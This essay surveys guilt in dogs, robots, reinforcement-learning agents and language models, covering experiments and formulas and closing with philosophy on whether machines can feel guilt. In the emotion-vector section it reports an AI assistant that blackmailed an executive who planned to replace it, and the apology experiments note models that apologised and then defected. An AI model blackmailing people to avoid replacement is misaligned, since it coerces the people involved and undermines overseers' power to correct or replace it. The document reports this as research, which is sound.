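If guilt has no reliable facial expression, observers have to rely more on behavior that requires some sacrifice. But guilty people sometimes punish themselves when they can't make amends to the victim, who may never find out. This private self-punishment may be a by-product of guilt that is genuine enough to convince people in public, since someone who felt guilt only in front of an audience would be a kind of faker.

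### The dog's guilty look

Many dog owners are sure they can see guilt when they come home to a chewed cushion and the dog flattens its ears, looks away and slinks off. Scientific American's *The Guilty Looking Companion* describes a 2009 experiment in which Alexandra Horowitz tested what causes this look. She varied whether the dog ate a forbidden treat and whether the owner scolded it.

Horowitz sometimes misled dog owners to test whether a dog's guilty look comes from having disobeyed or from being scolded. Each of 14 owners told their dog not to eat a treat and left the room. The dog then either got the treat or did not, and the owner came back and was told, truthfully or falsely, whether the dog had eaten it. Owners scolded dogs that they believed had disobeyed. The dogs looked guilty when scolded, whether or not they had eaten the treat, and scolding had the greatest effect on dogs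 that had obeyed.

In 2012, Julie Hecht and her colleagues tested a claim owners often make, that their dogs look guilty before anyone has said a word. They gave dogs a chance to break a rule about food on a table while their owners were out. The dogs that broke the rule greeted their owners no differently from those that did not.

A dog might also react to the evidence of a misdeed, such as an empty plate, because it has learned that scolding usually follows. To test this, other researchers separately varied whether dogs ate a forbidden food and whether food was visible when the owner returned. Neither changed how the dogs behaved, and owners did no better than chance at guessing whether their dogs had eaten the food. These experiments don't rule out guilt in dogs, but they do show that the guilty look is poor evidence of what a dog has done.

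Another article in Scientific American suggests that the dog may instead be anxious or trying to avoid its owner's anger. Wolves and dogs use similar submissive behaviour to reduce conflict and maintain their bonds. The look could therefore be an honest signal of submission that owners mistake for remorse. It can still be effective, since many owners in a survey by Hecht and her colleagues said it led them to scold their dogs less.

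Like the obedient dogs, Julle-Danière's participants had done nothing wrong. Someone in authority blamed them for losing data, and observers saw guilt in their faces. Many of the participants did feel guilty, which nobody has shown for the dogs, but in both cases an accusation was enough to produce a guilty look.

A dog, an insincere neighbour or a machine programmed to apologise can therefore restore a relationship by showing signs of guilt without feeling any. The fakers in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model fail because they defect again, not because they feel nothing. If Ben felt no remorse but apologised convincingly after each lapse and went back to watering the garden, he would be following the guilt-prone strategy exactly, and Nora would have no reason to prefer a neighbour who felt guilty.

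## Guilt in artificial agents

Engineers were building guilt into machines long before language models produced apologies. Their designs differ mainly in the information they require. Some machines respond to the results of their own actions, others compare their rewards with those of the other agents, and a few estimate what their partners expected.

### A guilt variable for military robots

Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, gave a simulated military robot a single number for guilt, which disabled its weapons as it rose. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the design in detail. One program blocks any attack that would break the laws of war. The guilt variable deals with attacks that pass this check but turn out worse than the robot predicted. After each attack, the robot compares the damage with its earlier estimate and,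 if the damage is clearly greater, adds

guilt = *a* × (weighted harm − threshold)

The scaling factor *a* falls from 1 to 0.5 as the mission becomes more important. Each civilian casualty has a weight of 1. Casualties beyond what the target's importance justified have a weight of 50, and excessive damage to buildings has a weight of 25. Criticism from human operators also raises the total.

In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter bombed an enemy unit after it had estimated that the strike would cause no civilian harm. Two civilians died and a nearby building was badly damaged. With *a* at 0.75 and no threshold, the helicopter added 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 50 + 25) = 57.75 to its guilt level. This disabled its guided bombs, so it attacked the next target with missiles and again caused unexpected casualties. Its guilt level then reached the maximum of 100, which disabled every weapon until an operator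 overrode the system or reviewed the mission.

The robot needs no information about what anyone thinks, only a reliable count of the damage. But its guilt depends heavily on whether it expected that damage. If it had expected the two deaths and the target had been important enough to justify them, they would have added at most 1.5 to its guilt. People, by contrast, usually feel guiltier about harm they foresaw. The designers leave foreseen harm to the program that approves attacks, so the guilt variable mostly records how wrong the robot's predictions were.

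The robot also can't make amends. Its guilt only rises during a mission, whereas agents in the evolutionary models can relieve theirs. Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily and, to show that the design could work, tested it only in simulation. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a later project to study how robots could reconcile ethical theories that recommend different actions.

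### Losing reward for being ahead

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion to this process. Each agent learned from

adjusted reward = own reward − α × (average amount others are ahead) − β × (average amount it is ahead of others)

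The α term is called envy, and the β term is called guilt. Agents rarely collect rewards at the same moment, so the comparison uses a running total in which older rewards count for less. With β at 0.05, one of the values that worked best, an agent loses 0.5 units of reward at each step that it is 10 units ahead of everyone else.

In a game called Cleanup, five agents collect apples, which stop growing if too much waste builds up in the water supply. Any agent can clear the waste, but the others pick apples while it does so. Ordinary learning agents failed to keep the water clean. When all five had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned and the group collected far more apples.

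When the researchers delayed the guilt deduction, its benefit disappeared. An agent that stays in the orchard gains apples now, while the shortage comes later, so it has trouble learning that staying causes the shortage. The deduction immediately makes free-riding less rewarding, much as Frank thought guilt does for impatient people.

Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, a game in which agents have to avoid picking apples too fast. Envy worked better there, because agents could fine one another. A fine took 1 unit from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target, and a single envious agent could restrain the other four.

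Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because the guilt term works only if most of the group has it. The term also ignores who caused an inequality. If hail flattened Ben's tomatoes and missed Nora's, an agent in Nora's place would lose reward for being ahead, though it had done nothing wrong. The agents were also given everyone's running total of rewards, which real partners may not share.

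### Tracking what a partner expected

Dung Nguyen and colleagues compared agents of this kind with guilt-averse ones in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. They used the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In one version the payoffs were:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
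| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. But two players who hunt hare can get stuck doing so, because neither gains by switching to stag alone.

Each agent estimates how likely its partner is to hunt stag, and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to do so. From these it works out φ, the reward it thinks the partner expected, and then learns from

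adjusted reward = own reward − θ × max(0, φ − partner's reward)

Suppose both estimates are 80 per cent, which makes φ 3.12. If the partner hunts hare, the agent gets 2 − 1.12θ for hunting hare and −0.12θ for hunting stag. If θ is above 2, the agent prefers stag whatever the partner does, so the pair can no longer settle on both hunting hare. But if φ is 2 or less, no value of θ prevents this, because two hare hunters then get at least as much as they expected.

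Guilt-averse agents that updated their estimate of what the partner expected cooperated more than those that never did, especially when both players were initially unlikely to cooperate. In a version of the stag hunt played on a four-by-four grid, selfish learners that started near the hares soon settled on hunting hares. Inequity-averse agents learned to hunt the stag together, guilt-averse agents learned faster, and those that updated their estimates learned fastest.

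This is evidence that an updated estimate works better than a fixed one. It doesn't show that cooperation required theory of mind, since the inequity-averse agents cooperated without it. The first comparison also used a θ of 200, so an agent would give up 200 units to spare its partner a shortfall of one. A value just over 2 would have been enough once expectations were high.

The theory of mind in these agents is also very simple. After each game, an agent moves its estimate of what its partner expects towards what it has just done itself, so the estimate mostly reflects its own past behaviour. An agent that keeps hunting hares will come to estimate that its partner expects this, and will stop feeling guilty. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that both agents learn after every game whether the other was following a cooperative plan, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

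### Apologies from language models

More recent research studies language models, which are trained to predict human text and then to act as assistants. They apologise readily, although nobody programmed a guilt variable into them. The Anh Han, who helped create the model of social and non-social guilt, has since worked on experiments that test whether these apologies predict what the language models do next.

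In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told two copies of a language model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and chose its next move. They tested GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had supposedly defected, and rarely otherwise. After apologising for exploiting a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 cooperated 96 per cent of the time and Gemini 99 per cent. Claude cooperated 73 per cent of the time after such an apology and 41 per cent when it had not apologised. Mistral cooperated only 48 per cent of the time after apologising, and it also apologised when its partner had exploited it. In the 30 trials of this kind without any history, both copies of Mistral apologised and then defected.

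In other trials, all four models received an invented history of the previous round. After mutual defection, Claude apologised about 98 per cent of the time if the history showed both copies apologising, but 42 per cent of the time if it showed only Claude apologising. Gemini nearly always apologised in both cases. As a rough comparison, Claude's pattern is closer to social guilt and Gemini's to non-social guilt, though Claude may just have been continuing a pattern in the prompt.

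In a second experiment, a copy that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. The table shows what happened after a copy had exploited its partner, with 30 trials for each model.

| Model | Trials with compensation | Compensating copy then cooperated | Both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 36% | 21% |
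| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 60% | 3% |

In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, apologies that require a sacrifice keep out fakers because fakers have to apologise so often. In this experiment, compensation was a poor predictor of what Claude and Mistral would do. This is less surprising given that the penalty points were only numbers in a prompt and the experiment ended after the next move, so a copy that gave up points lost nothing it could have used later.

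The experiment has other limits as a test of guilt. The researchers assigned the original defections, so the models were apologising for choices they hadn't made. At least one Claude copy described the defecting option as the cooperative one, so some broken promises may have been mistakes. Since each model played only against itself, the results don't show how it would treat a partner that behaved differently.

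### Regretful faces

Another experiment tested how models respond to a partner's display of regret. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners and see a picture of the partner's face after each round. Some partners looked regretful after exploiting the model and happy after mutual cooperation. Others looked happy after exploiting it and regretful after mutual cooperation, as though they had missed a chance.

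The faces affected how often three older models cooperated. In an analysis that also included human players, cooperation averaged 55 per cent with the first kind of partner and 44 per cent with the second. The faces had no significant overall effect on three newer models that reason before they answer. These models cooperated 91 per cent of the time when a partner's moves were generous and 18 per cent when they were exploitative. In one case, Claude 4.6 took a partner's regretful look as genuine remorse but defected anyway, because the partner had just defected.

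The newer models behaved more like tit-for-tat players than like agents with adaptive social guilt. They would be harder to fool by repeatedly looking sorry without acting any differently. However, each set of faces combined regret with other expressions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of regret. The newer models also differ from the older ones in their training, so reasoning may not explain the change in behavior.

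In the last round with generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Defecting in the last round could not provoke retaliation, so a player who cooperated then might be guilt-averse, but might also be following a rule of returning favours.

### What happens inside a language model

An artificial agent's choices and apologies don't reveal what produces them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion concepts in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, including "guilty". For each word, they averaged the model's activity while it processed the stories, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the resulting direction in the model's activity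 an emotion vector.

The vector for "guilty" made words such as "conscience" and "blamed" more likely. The researchers also tested the vectors on messages that described a situation without naming the emotion. The message for guilt came from someone who had forgotten their mother's birthday and whose mother had found out they were at a party instead of calling her.

The model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's. An agent with social guilt needs a distinction like this to tell its partner's guilt from its own. But the model uses the same two representations for any pair of speakers, and neither is specific to the assistant.

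Emotion vectors can change what the model does. In one test, an AI assistant found out that an executive who was about to replace it was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" vector increased blackmail, and strengthening the "calm" vector reduced it. The obvious experiment for guilt would be to strengthen the "guilty" vector after a model has exploited a partner and see whether it makes amends or only apologises more.

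The vectors mostly reflected the emotion relevant at that point in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the assistant, though the model can access earlier parts of a conversation. By contrast, the guilt of Arkin and Ulam's robot stays on record until the mission ends.

Critics doubt that the vectors amount to emotions even in a functional sense. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the vectors may represent kinds of situation that tend to go with emotions. If so, the "guilty" vector might stand for something like "one person has let another down", which an agent has to recognise before it can feel guilty. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that classifying situations and shaping replies is only part of what emotions do. In animals, they also redirect attention, speed up decisions and prepare the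 body to act.

The first objection seems stronger for guilt than for some other emotions, because guilt depends heavily on what happened and who was responsible. Strengthening a vector can't settle the matter by itself, since changing how the model represents a situation could also change its behavior.

### Does a language model already have the costly part?

In the evolutionary models, an agent with social guilt gives up some payoff to find out about its partner's guilt. A language model may already have much of what it needs to recognize guilt in others, because representing what a character in a story feels and believes helps it predict what the character will say next. Developers pay for this training because they want a model that can write and hold conversations. Kurth suggests that people, too, could infer what others thought and felt before they felt guilt.

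Considering another person's mental state takes a language model computing time. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) reports that adding a step for this made small models use an average of 47 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) and added about 4.5 seconds a turn on a single processor.

Harder problems usually take more tokens. *Who Knows What* (2026) measured one method that used GPT-4o on three theory-of-mind tests. The method used about 7,000 tokens on one test, 19,000 on a test about social interactions and 23,000 on a test about nested beliefs. The choice of method affected token use even more than the choice of test. With a smaller model, one method used 225,000 tokens on the nested-belief test, while another used 33,000.

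*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more reasoning was associated with worse performance on complex theory-of-mind tasks. One small model did better with a 1,500-token limit on its reasoning than with unlimited reasoning or none. In the guilt models, by contrast, a higher social cost doesn't affect accuracy.

The effect on guilt depends on how large this expense is relative to what is at stake. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) reported that having Claude 3.7 Sonnet play one role in a game about other players' knowledge cost roughly 10 cents. If an agent spent that much checking on a partner, it would be spending a tenth of the cost of a $1 favour, or a ten-thousandth of the cost of a $1,000 one. A social cost of a tenth was enough to halve the success of social guilt in one of the well-mixed populations, but a ten-thousandth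 would hardly matter.

Social guilt probably requires little processing for a language model that makes valuable agreements, but the model may lack evidence about its partner. Nora could not tell whether Ben's silence meant trust or forgetfulness, and a language model in her place would have the same problem even if it knew a lot about people in general.

### Choosing what guilt should depend on

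An agent that responds only to its own wrongdoing takes little computation to run and is easy to inspect, because its owner can read the record of broken rules. But other agents can exploit it as easily as they exploit the non-social agents in the evolutionary models.

Giving an agent information about its partners creates other weaknesses. If it forgives anyone who apologises, a dishonest partner can easily produce a false apology. If its guilt depends on what others expected, a partner can get more out of it by exaggerating those expectations, for example by claiming to have counted on it for months. Checking what partners do gives some protection against both tricks, but an agent that relies entirely on their conduct is practising reciprocity and has little use for information about their guilt.

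The payoffs from the evolutionary models also apply to designed agents, since they depend only on how two strategies play against each other. The results about which strategy spreads apply less well. In an evolving population, non-social agents displace social ones once everybody cooperates, because checking the other player is then wasteful. But a designer can keep the check in case a defector appears.

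Designers also have options that the model leaves out. They can make an agent cooperate from the start, whereas every guilt-prone agent in the model begins by defecting. They can choose which agents meet, so that simple non-social agents deal mainly with reliable partners. They may not need a guilt cost. In the model, the guilt cost γ must exceed c so that agents don't gain by feeling guilty and defecting again, but a programmer can write the rule "after defecting, cooperate". A guilt cost is still useful if outsiders can't inspect the program and need some other reason to trust it.

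However, selection can return in other ways. If businesses keep replacing their agents with whichever earns most, they are copying successful strategies, as the agents in the model do. A firm might then drop the checks because its partners have been honest for years, leaving itself vulnerable to the next dishonest one. Further training can have a similar effect if it rewards an agent only for profit.

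### Functional and felt guilt

A machine has functional guilt if some internal state functions as guilt does, such as by registering a wrong and prompting repair, and felt guilt if that state also hurts. Pereira and colleagues explicitly model strategies without subjective experience. In their work, "self-punishment" means subtracting γ from a score, so the success of a guilt-prone strategy is no evidence about whether a machine following it would suffer.

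Arkin and colleagues state that their robot does not experience guilt as a person might, and Sofroniew and colleagues say that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience.

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any machine could feel guilty. Functionalists think a state with the right causes and effects would be felt guilt, whatever the machine is made of. On that view, a score that falls by γ is almost certainly too simple, but a more elaborate system might qualify. Others, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, think consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case a program could reproduce everything guilt does and feel nothing. Either view is hard to test on language models, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch points out, because they learned from human descriptions of feelings and can produce convincing reports of guilt whether or not they feel any.

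If a machine could feel guilt, its designers would have both moral and practical reasons to keep the penalty from guilt low. For many purposes, they could avoid the problem by building an agent that repairs the harm it does without being punished for it.
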